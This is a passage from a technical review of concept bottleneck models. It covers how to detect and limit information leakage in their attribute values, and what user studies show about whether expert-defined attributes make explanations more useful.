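The next check against those labels is calibration. If an attribute is present in 95% of the images that get a value of 0.7, an expert who reviews uncertain values will waste time on easy cases. VH-CBM's results suggest that good calibration is possible with few labels.

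Neither good calibration nor high accuracy rules out leakage. Suppose that chest stripes are visible in 81% of song sparrow photographs and 87% of Savannah sparrow photographs. A network that recognizes the species and outputs the corresponding frequency is perfectly calibrated, even if it never uses the chest. On two synthetic datasets, every attribute-based model that Almudévar and colleagues tested predicted the attributes with 100% accuracy, but the models differed greatly in how much other information their attribute values contained.

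### Disentanglement scores

Disentanglement scores test whether each value carries information about its own attribute only. In the simplest version, the analyst trains small classifiers to predict each attribute from each value alone. If the attributes are independent, the "striped chest" value should predict "striped chest" well and "hooked bill" no better than chance. In Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial task, the areas under the ROC curve for the wrong attributes were above 0.6 (chance is 0.5), even when the list of attributes was complete.

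Real attributes are correlated, so one can legitimately predict another to some extent. A score called OIS allows for this by comparing how the values relate to one another with how the labels do. Another score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures whether images with similar labels get similar values.

These scores use only the listed attributes, so they cannot directly detect information about anything else, such as the background. To test whether the scores can still indicate such leakage indirectly, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known attributes from training and measured how much the values revealed about the withheld attributes. Models with worse CKA and OIS scores generally leaked more. The rank correlations were between 0.66 and 0.95 in absolute value, compared with 0.43 to 0.99 for an ordinary disentanglement score. Each correlation rests on fewer than ten models, so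 the scores are better suited to comparing versions of one model than to certifying that a model is free of leakage.

A model can also score well because the test measures the wrong numbers. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept whitening model that met all of Chen and colleagues' purity criteria. They could still predict each of three attributes from any of the model's axes. The criteria use one summary number per axis, while the later layers receive a whole map of activations. Whitening also removes only correlations, which leaves other kinds of statistical dependence in place.

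### Masking the attribute's own region

Many attributes belong to a particular part of the image. Covering a bird's tail should change the value for "tail color", but covering its bill should not. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran this test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), using CUB birds and COCO scenes, where the attributes are objects. The table gives the average change in an attribute's value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

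| Model and data | Own region covered | Another attribute's region covered |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM, scenes | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the bird images, covering the right part had hardly more effect than covering a wrong one. In one photograph, the CBM still predicted the tail color after the tail was covered, presumably from the head and body. The voted labels explain much of this, since training on them rewards a network for inferring the tail's appearance from the species. The CBM did somewhat better on the scenes, where each image has its own labels. A CEM's values change little wherever the mask is, so this table does not support Raman and colleagues' view of CEMs as a possible improvement.

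Failures also occurred with simple drawings of triangles and squares, in which the shape on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. A seven-layer concept bottleneck model predicted every shape correctly and passed the masking test. But an algorithm that searched for the most damaging changes outside an attribute's region could move that attribute's predicted value from 0 to 1. Neither weight penalties nor training on such altered images fixed this without lowering accuracy. The altered drawings are unlike anything a camera would produce, so the masking results are more relevant to ordinary use.

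An attribute can pass this test and still leak information about the species. For example, the value for "tail color" may identify the species if it depends only on the tail but encodes its exact shade. The test also does not apply to attributes without a region, such as overall size. In addition, a black patch may disturb a network for reasons unrelated to the attribute.

### Correcting attributes and watching the class

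If the second stage uses the attributes as intended, replacing wrong values with right ones should improve the class predictions. The model fails this check if its error rate stays flat or rises as people correct more attributes. In the sparrow example, a birder who correctly confirms the stripes on a song sparrow changes the stripe value from 0.81 to 1. This raises the score for "Savannah sparrow" from −3 to 16, making the classifier certain of the wrong species. Almudévar and colleagues observed the error rate rise in ordinary CBMs after corrections to many attributes.

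Good results on this check do not prove that the network's own attribute values are right. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained an ordinary network on CUB without any attribute loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of its neurons with true attribute labels and penalized errors in the predicted class. Correcting these neurons then improved the network's class predictions. Without corrections, however, they were much poorer attribute detectors than a CBM's neurons, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81 compared with 0.94. The check measures how the second stage responds to values that a person enters, so it provides little evidence about the values that the network computes itself.

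### Testing on shifted data

Leaked information may depend on details that change between hospitals or cameras. If a new camera raises every "striped chest" value by 0.04, the song sparrows get a value of 0.85, and the model assigns them a probability of 0.73 for "Savannah sparrow". The attribute still rounds to "present", so its accuracy stays at 100%, but the class prediction becomes wrong. A class accuracy that falls much further than attribute accuracy is a warning sign of leakage.

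The analyst should also repeat the corrections on the new data. Espinosa Zarlenga cites *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) for evidence that, after such a shift, leakage can make corrections much less helpful. New data can also expose an incomplete list of attributes, as the unfamiliar feet did in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot benchmark. However, a drop in accuracy has many possible causes, and the check covers only the kinds of shift for which someone has collected images.

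### Adding the bottleneck that CBMs lack

Almudévar and colleagues say leakage occurs because the CBM's loss does not penalize extra information. A value could encode the whole image and still have a perfect attribute loss, so in their view CBMs never had a bottleneck.

Their minimal CBM adds one. It penalizes the information that a value carries about the image beyond the attribute label, I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ). For yes-or-no attributes, this becomes a simple squared distance:

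L = L_class + βL_attr + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the attribute's logit and the target tⱼ is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The sparrows' values of 0.81 and 0.87 correspond to logits of 1.45 and 1.90, so their penalties are 2.40 and 1.21 (times γ). Both penalties reach zero only when the two species have the same logit. Training also adds random noise to the logits, which makes small differences between them hard to use. A birder who corrects an attribute can simply enter 3 or −3, without having to guess a suitable value from the training data.

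Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage as the percentage of uncertainty about withheld attributes that the values removed, beyond what the listed attributes' labels already removed. Each table cell gives this percentage followed by class accuracy. MPI3D contains pictures of a robot arm holding objects, and its listed attributes provide little information about the class.

| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
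|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% / 100.0% | 19.8% / 72.1% | 3.8% / 77.4% |
| CBM | 28.1% / 99.9% | 18.5% / 73.8% | 3.8% / 77.6% |
| CEM | 43.2% / 100.0% | 27.2% / 73.1% | 3.9% / 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% / 92.7% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 3.4% / 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% / 24.9% | 17.6% / 70.5% | 2.4% / 73.5% |

The MPI3D column strongly supports their diagnosis. The CBM classified nearly every object correctly using attributes that should not have been enough to do so, and its accuracy fell sharply once the penalty had removed the extra information. CBMs also kept information that was useless for the class, such as the arm's vertical position, while minimal CBMs removed it completely.

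The penalty is much less effective on photographs. Even at its strongest, it lowered leakage on CIFAR-10 only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and the reduction on CUB was within the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is difficult on varied data. Corrections worked better than in ordinary CBMs, though, so the penalty may still be worthwhile when people will use the classifier interactively.

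### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Experts' lists of attributes are usually incomplete, so a classifier limited to them will be inaccurate, and few people will use it. He proposes allowing "benign" leakage instead. Each attribute's representation must split into a part C̄ that corrections change and a remainder R that they leave alone. Leakage is benign if the remainders contain all the information about the class that the attributes lack (sufficiency) and each attribute's own information about the class is in its C̄ (localization).

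To encourage this, he adds to the loss the class error after setting every listed attribute to its true value, much as Marcou and colleagues do in Res-SCBM. If corrections leave R intact, the lowest achievable value of this term is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can lower the term only by putting more of the missing information into R. The loss does not directly enforce localization, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to emerge because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected value is simpler than encoding the same attribute again elsewhere.

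His main example is a CBM for CUB with 22 listed attributes and 500 free units. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM with the same list. The two models predicted the attributes almost equally well, and corrections helped the leaky one more. He also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two independent CBMs with different random starts. Without the added term, only 2.0 were the same.

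These results show that corrections can still be useful when there is leakage. They are consistent with Almudévar and colleagues' results, because an ordinary CBM has no term that protects corrections.

His reply to the objection that leakage makes models less interpretable is less convincing. He writes that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if the second stage receives only rounded attribute values, those values and their weights account for the whole prediction, though they may not account for the bird's true species. Comparing the largest weights also ignores the combined effect of the small ones. If five attributes contribute 2 each to a score and 500 free units contribute 0.05 each, the attributes add 10 and the free units add 25. Debot and Marra's test, which switches off the extra information and counts how many predictions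 change, would have measured how much the model depends on the free units.

Critics also worry that leakage lets a classifier rely on misleading cues. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this concern legitimate but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. But a dermatologist may use named attributes mainly to catch such cues. A ruler at the edge of the photograph, for example, could influence the diagnosis through the free units without appearing in the explanation.

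*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting that well-controlled leakage about the class may be useful but calling leakage between attributes always undesirable. It seems right to make this distinction and also to give the extra information its own channel. A user can measure a separate channel or switch it off, but has no practical way to separate stripes from species in a value of 0.87.

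### When the expert list and the network disagree

A missing attribute can also change how the listed ones relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes locations by their distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a traveller who descends below the surface gets closer to both, which makes no sense to someone without the attribute "depth".

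To look for such conflicts, they compare three models trained on the same activations: a CBM, an SAE and an ordinary classifier. The CBM provides a direction q for each expert attribute, and the SAE provides a direction d for each discovered one. The similarity of two directions is

S(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq · dᵀFd),

where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over examples near the classifier's decision boundary, p is the predicted probability and g is the gradient of the score. Two directions are therefore similar if moving along them has similar effects on the class prediction.

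Suppose two expert attributes have a similarity of −0.2, but one SAE direction has similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to them. This direction conflicts with the pair because it is positively similar to both attributes, while they are negatively similar to each other. The pair's frustration is the product of the two similarities, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If several directions conflict with the pair, the largest product is used, and if none do, the frustration is zero.

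In 600 artificial datasets, concept bottleneck models (CBMs) were less accurate when the missing attributes conflicted with the listed ones than when they reinforced them. Ordinary networks did equally well in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task harder. The measure was higher in the datasets with conflicts, but a version based on ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably detect the conflicts.

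Parisini and colleagues then trained CBMs to distinguish gulls from terns using "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape". These two attributes usually occur together, but a solid wing pattern tends to occur with white upperparts and without a gull-like shape. Adding the wing pattern as an attribute lowered the frustration between the original two. In detecting sarcastic headlines, the frustration between "positive" and "negative" also fell when they added the intensity of feeling.

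This is weak evidence that the method can find gaps in a real list, because the p-value was 0.049 in both tasks and the researchers had chosen the third attribute knowing that it conflicted with the others. The measure also requires the ordinary classifier to be nonlinear. If the classifier's score were a linear function of the activations, g would be the same everywhere, all similarities would be 1 or −1, and no conflict could appear, no matter what the experts had left out. At best, the method gives an expert an SAE direction to inspect and perhaps name.

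### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round the attribute values before the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose attributes contained no information about the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded values but fell to about 50%, as it should, when they were rounded. Averaging repeated predictions to account for uncertainty brought the leakage back if the averaged values were unrounded.

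On real images, the accuracy lost by passing on only yes-or-no values depends on the list of attributes. Almudévar and colleagues tested two kinds of CBM that do this, and they were 2 to 4 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary CBM at predicting the class on CUB, and 5 to 12 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. With Marcou and colleagues' list of 22 bird attributes, the model with rounded values was 17 points less accurate than a CEM. Rounding is also not a complete solution, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no attributes can together capture a surprising amount about an image.

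The minimal CBM's strongest penalty reduced accuracy by about 4 points on CUB and 3 on CIFAR-10, and its weakest reduced it by at most about 1. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term did not reduce accuracy and lengthened the training of a CEM by only about 10%, but it leaves the free units unexplained. More varied training data may also help. Raman and colleagues found that attribute values became more consistent among images with the same label when the training set contained more combinations of attributes. Adding combinations requires collecting unusual examples, such as a wooden carriage with wheels.

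Mahinpei and colleagues also suggest checking how much accuracy drops when the values are rounded. If the class is much easier to predict from the unrounded values, the list is probably missing something or divides the attributes in the wrong places. An expert can then look at the images that the classifier gets right only with unrounded values and try to name the property that distinguishes them.

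## Whether prior knowledge makes explanations more useful to people

Even if an attribute means exactly what the experts intended, the explanation may not help its readers. An explanation can be useful in three ways. People may understand it, meaning they recognize its attributes and agree on what to call them. They may use it to predict the classifier's output. Or it may help them make better decisions of their own. A radiologist cares mostly about her decisions, but understanding and prediction are easier to measure.

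### Understanding, prediction and decisions

FLINT's survey measured understanding by having people judge descriptions of attributes. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a stricter test in which 72 people tried to find the one image out of five that did not share an attribute, chose another image that did, and named attributes in one or two words. *ConEx* (2026) uses such names to score whether different people name the same attribute similarly and whether different attributes of a class get different names. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had participants predict a text classifier's output from explanations. It compares its attributes only with those of other methods that use no attribute labels, so it cannot show whether an expert's list would have worked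 better.

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how well they can use it. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 participants predicted an artificial agent's actions more accurately from decision trees than from text, but preferred the text. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that informative explanations improved users' scores on a task, but that a survey alone might not have distinguished them from empty explanations.

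People's decisions are the hardest thing for explanations to improve. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* calls the evidence inconclusive on whether explanations that list the most important input features make users more accurate. Few experiments have tested how well people make decisions with a concept bottleneck model (CBM), and the largest is from 2026.

### Four levels of support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Everyone judged ten items without feedback and received one of four levels of support:

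- no support;
- the class predicted by a CBM;
- the predicted class, plus which of six attributes the CBM had detected;
- the same information, plus the option to switch attributes on or off and see whether the predicted class changed.

The email attributes included time pressure and a request to reply, and the bird attributes included a striped chest and a white throat. The CBM was right on eight of each person's ten items, so someone who always followed it would score 80%.

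The sparrow study avoided some common problems with CUB. Bogani and colleagues trained the attribute detectors on photographs of other species, so the detectors could not fit their labels by learning to recognize the two sparrow species. They also chose test photographs that showed all six attributes clearly and checked CUB's species-level labels by hand. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

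| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Class and editable attributes | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, both groups with attributes did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group with only the predicted class did not. However, the differences of 3 and 4 points between the attribute groups and the group with only the predicted class were not significant either, so the results do not establish that attributes are better than the predicted class alone.

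The attributes may have helped in different ways in the two tasks. When the CBM misclassified an email, 68% of answers were still correct with fixed attributes, compared with 55% with the predicted class alone, so the attributes apparently helped people notice mistakes. On the sparrows, people with fixed attributes did better mainly when the CBM was right (90% compared with 85%, not a significant difference). When it was wrong, the published averages imply that unaided people got roughly 70% of the birds right, compared with 60% for people with editable attributes. This difference is also uncertain because the CBM misclassified so few birds, but it doesn't suggest that the attributes fully protected people from being misled by wrong predictions.

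In the email study, only the groups with attributes read short instructions explaining which attributes point to fraud and which to legitimate mail. Part of their advantage could come from these instructions rather than from anything the CBM detected.

### Who edits the attributes

People mostly edited attributes that the CBM had got wrong. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Participants classified 88% of the sparrows correctly when they had edited at least one attribute and 79% when they had not. For the emails, editing made no difference to accuracy.

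About a third of the people who could edit attributes never did (31 of 87 for the emails and 30 of 86 for the sparrows). When Bogani and colleagues left these people out, accuracy on the sparrows rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% with the predicted class alone (p = 0.049). Their conclusion that CBMs can outperform uninterpretable advice depends heavily on this comparison.

People who chose to edit may also have looked at the birds more carefully, so the result may partly reflect self-selection. Judging from the averages, the 30 people who never edited got about 77% of the sparrows right. The group with fixed attributes had the same information and got 82% right, so the people who never edited may have been less careful or less able, although with only 30 people a gap this size could be chance. Excluding them raises the average of the group that could edit, but no similar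 exclusion was made in the group that saw only the predicted class.

Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the same exclusion did not help as much on the emails. This is only partly convincing, since care may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph than when it depends on the tone of an email. Self-selection does not affect the comparison between the original groups, where the option to edit added only one point on the sparrows and none on the emails.

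In the sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of the people they had recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The unaided people who remained may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it is.

### When attributes are likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude from the two studies that a CBM is more likely to help when users are unsure of the answer, the attributes are objective and easy to identify, and users are willing to interact with the model. All three conditions are plausible, but the experiments do not separate the effects of the first two, because the emails were familiar and had vague attributes, while the sparrows were unfamiliar and had clear ones. Two of the researchers who independently labelled the test items agreed on 90% of the bird attributes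 and 74% of the email attributes.

The email CBM was also bad at detecting some of its attributes. On a test set of 1,000 emails, it found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests to reply, even though it classified over 90% of the emails correctly. Better attribute detection might have made the explanations more useful even if the task had stayed the same.

Wrong attributes may make people reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of sparrow photographs that the CBM had classified correctly, each additional wrong attribute lowered the odds of a correct answer by 28% for people who could not edit the attributes and raised them by 21% for people who could. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and no photograph had more than two wrong attributes. If the effect is real, a pathologist who sees a wrong granule color next to a correct diagnosis would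 benefit from being able to correct the color.

### Clinicians and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested experts as well as lay people. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten lesions as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, with help from a CBM that had 22 clinical signs as attributes. The CBM classified seven of the ten lesions correctly. All twelve clinicians could edit the signs, and seven did. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five 78.0%. The study had no unaided group and no group that saw only the predicted class, so it cannot show whether the CBM improved the clinicians' diagnoses.

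When clinicians edited a sign, their diagnosis matched the CBM's original one in 66% of cases, compared with 82% when they didn't. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing brought the clinicians' trust closer to the CBM's true accuracy of 70%. But clinicians have more reason to edit a sign when they already doubt the diagnosis, so doubt could explain both the edits and the disagreement.

The lay study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of Blackjack. A CBM suggested moves in all but the first game. The participants were split into eight groups of 13. Four groups had a CBM that chose the best move 99% of the time, and the other four had one that did so 81% of the time. Within each set of four, one group saw only the suggested move, one also saw attributes (such as the sum of the player's cards), one could edit the attributes, and one could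 edit them and also saw saliency maps. Furby and colleagues scored the players' moves against a standard strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not affect the scores.

Players agreed with the CBM more often when they saw attributes, and more often still on moves where they edited one (87% compared with 77%). Seeing the attributes raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate CBM and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one. A one-sided test gives p = 0.042 for the two together, which is weak evidence because the study ran several such tests. Editing attributes did not significantly raise accuracy further. According to the paper's summary, better agreement did not significantly raise accuracy, which fits the results for editing attributes but not for seeing them.

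With the inaccurate CBM and no saliency maps, players who edited attributes made correct moves 84% of the time, compared with 76% for players who did not edit. With the accurate CBM, the editors did slightly worse than the others. This makes sense if editing helps only when there are errors to correct, but each comparison involves just 13 people.

Koh and colleagues had only simulated corrections, whereas Furby and colleagues had people make them. Participants usually changed two or three attributes on the items they edited. In most cases these edits made the attributes more accurate, but they improved the CBM's class prediction only for the inaccurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that people and the CBM rely on different attributes. For example, if a clinician corrects the sign that matters most to her but its weight in the CBM is close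 to zero, the diagnosis will not change.

### Explanations trained on dermatologists' annotations

A larger study of dermatologists found a small gain in accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier on explanations that dermatologists had annotated, so it could identify a lesion's diagnostic characteristics and show where they are. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

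The gain is statistically significant (p = 0.013) but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Since everyone saw the explanations second, a second look at the same lesions may account for some of the gain. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of a second look.

An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), found that such explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and trust in the system compared with plain AI support. More trust is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy. The Blackjack players agreed with their CBM more when they edited attributes, but they did not play significantly better.

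### How many attributes people can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their CBMs to six attributes because *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had suggested that people cannot handle long lists. Its participants were 125 crowdworkers with little knowledge of machine learning, who each saw ten photographs of scenes. Three groups marked which attributes were present in each photograph, using a list of 8, 16 or 32 attributes depending on the group. The interface added up the weights of the marked attributes to score each of four classes. Participants then guessed which class the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw example photographs of each class instead of attributes.

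| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present attributes recognized | Classifier's choice identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 attributes | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 attributes | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the attribute groups, the last column shows how often the attributes that participants marked gave the classifier's choice the highest score. This figure would have been 100% if participants had marked every attribute correctly, because the researchers used only photographs for which the true attributes gave the right answer. The entire shortfall is therefore due to participants' recognition errors. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The advantage of attributes over example photographs is small compared with the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 22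 to 30 points.

Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend using fewer than 32 attributes. They base this limit mainly on a separate question about participants' preferences, not on a sharp drop in performance at 32. Recognition had already dropped by 11 points between 8 and 16 attributes, while prediction hardly changed between 8 and 32. When participants saw how many of the classifier's predictions each length of explanation could account for, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 attributes and only 6% chose 64. The researchers note that developers debugging a classifier might accept longer explanations than lay users.

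Rushing could explain some of the recognition errors. The median time works out to about 2.2 seconds per attribute with 8 attributes and 1.4 seconds with 32. A dermatologist who has to justify a diagnosis would presumably spend longer on each sign.

Long lists can also contain unreliable attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of a standard image network to recognize CUB's attributes. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted for how common each attribute is. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with the attribute above images without it. The median score was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. They therefore advise using only attributes that are easier to learn than the class they explain.

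These limits conflict with the need for a complete list of attributes. Six attributes may be enough to separate two sparrow species but not 200 bird species, and AnyBottle needed hundreds for skin lesions. A designer could keep a long list and show only the attributes that contribute most to each prediction. The explanation would be readable but would leave out the small contributions, which can add up.

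### Decision trees with and without an ontology

The CBMs that Bogani and Furby tested had learned from labels for every attribute on their lists. Neither study varied how much prior knowledge went into the model, so their results concern the value of showing attributes to people and do not establish whether people would have done worse with attributes that a network had discovered by itself.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, did vary the knowledge, although with decision trees instead of learned attributes. They started from Trepan, an algorithm that explains a trained network by building a tree that imitates its predictions. At each branch, Trepan picks the feature with the highest information gain, which means the feature that best separates the network's predicted classes. Their version,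 Trepan Reloaded, multiplies this gain by

log n(X) / log N,

where N is the number of concepts in an ontology of the subject and n(X) is the number that fall under feature X. The aim is to favor general concepts, which they expect people to understand more easily. In their example with 13 concepts, "entity" covers 12 of them and keeps 97% of its gain, while "loan applicant" covers 2 and keeps only 27%.

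A feature that is missing from the ontology gets a gain of zero, so the tree never uses it. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, and both disappeared from the example tree, which then split on gender first. People may find this tree easier to read, but an applicant whom the network rejected because of her credit history could not learn the reason from it.

The user study had 63 participants, of whom 34 saw trees about loans and 29 saw trees about heart disease. Each participant worked with trees of three sizes, with and without the ontology, and did not know which ones used the ontology. The table shows how often they answered correctly and how long they took on average.

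| Task | Correct, no ontology | Correct, with ontology | Time, no ontology | Time, with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement about what affects the outcome | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants also rated the trees built with the ontology as easier to understand. These trees agreed with the network only slightly less often than trees built without the ontology, by 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 for heart disease. They were also a little simpler in structure, but the effect on the first two tasks remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

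This is the most direct evidence that prior knowledge can make an explanation easier to use, and the improvements are large. However, the study measured only understanding and prediction, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, so the results do not show that anyone would make better decisions about loans or patients. The study also used only six pairs of trees, and its statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between trees. Some of the benefit might come from restricting the tree to fewer features, whichever they are, much as Caranzano and colleagues found that random wiring often worked as well as biological knowledge. A control with a scrambled ontology would have helped test this.

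### Explanations adapted to the user

Another approach leaves the classifier as it is and fits the explanation to what the user already knows. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) adds a penalty for incompatibility with the user's knowledge to the usual criteria for a good explanation. The penalty can, for example, count the features in the explanation that the user doesn't know. A patient who understands blood pressure but not electrocardiograms would then get an explanation in terms of blood pressure where possible. The designer can instead look for an explanation that adds to what the user knows, which might suit a cardiologist better.

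*A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea with two more methods and compares their explanations with those of other methods on benchmark datasets. Such tests can confirm that an explanation uses familiar features, but not that it helps the patient.

Some evidence comes from finance. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* describes a peer-to-peer lending experiment that used domain knowledge identified by expert decision makers. *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on financial decisions by non-experts, reports that adding expert domain knowledge to explanations improved task performance. Here, as with the instructions in Bogani and colleagues' email study, knowledge can help users directly, even if the AI's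 predictions and attributes stay the same.

### An experiment that varies the knowledge

To test whether expert attributes make explanations more useful, researchers would have to give similar users the same task with models that received different amounts of prior knowledge. Bogani and colleagues' sparrow task is a good starting point. One model would discover six attributes without labels, for example by selecting SAE units. Another would learn three attributes from an expert's labels and discover three more, and a third would learn all six from labels. All three would use the same pretrained network and show six attributes per photograph, to keep the explanations the same length.

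The choice of the three labelled attributes matters because "striped chest" may be more useful than "white throat". There are 20 ways to choose three attributes out of six. Training a model for each set of three and randomly assigning participants to the models would keep the result from depending on any one choice.

If a birder named the discovered attributes after training, they would be adding prior knowledge to the model that is supposed to have none. The fairest solution is to show participants in every group each attribute through the photographs that activate it most. A separate comparison could test the effect of adding names. All groups, including those without attributes, should also get the same lesson on telling the two species apart.

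More accurate class predictions could help people even if the explanations did not. The main comparison should therefore use photographs for which all the models predict the same class, so that every group sees the same mistakes. A second comparison, using a random sample of photographs and each model's own predictions, would measure the total benefit of prior knowledge.

The experiment needs a group that gets no help, a group that sees only the predicted class, and a group that gets misleading explanations, such as the expert attributes with their values shuffled between photographs. If the last group did as well as people shown the real values, simply having an explanation would be enough to account for the benefit.

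Each participant could complete three tasks, one for each meaning of usefulness:

1. Decide whether a new photograph has a given attribute, which tests understanding.
2. Predict the model's class from the attributes before seeing it.
3. Identify the species with the model's help.

The researchers should randomize the order of the model's mistakes and record how much each person knows about birds. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) reports that early mistakes by an image classifier lowered the trust of people with domain knowledge for the rest of the session. Experts may also gain more from expert attributes, because they can tell when one is wrong.

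The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. To detect a difference d between two groups with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their scores. If everyone has an 80% chance of getting each of ten photographs right, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016. A difference of 3 percentage points then requires about 280 people per group, and more if people differ in skill. Bogani and colleagues had 85 to 95 per group, so a real benefit of 3 or 4 points over the bare prediction could easily have escaped them. Showing each person 40 photographs would reduce the requirement to about 70 if skill were equal, but at the risk of tiring the participants.
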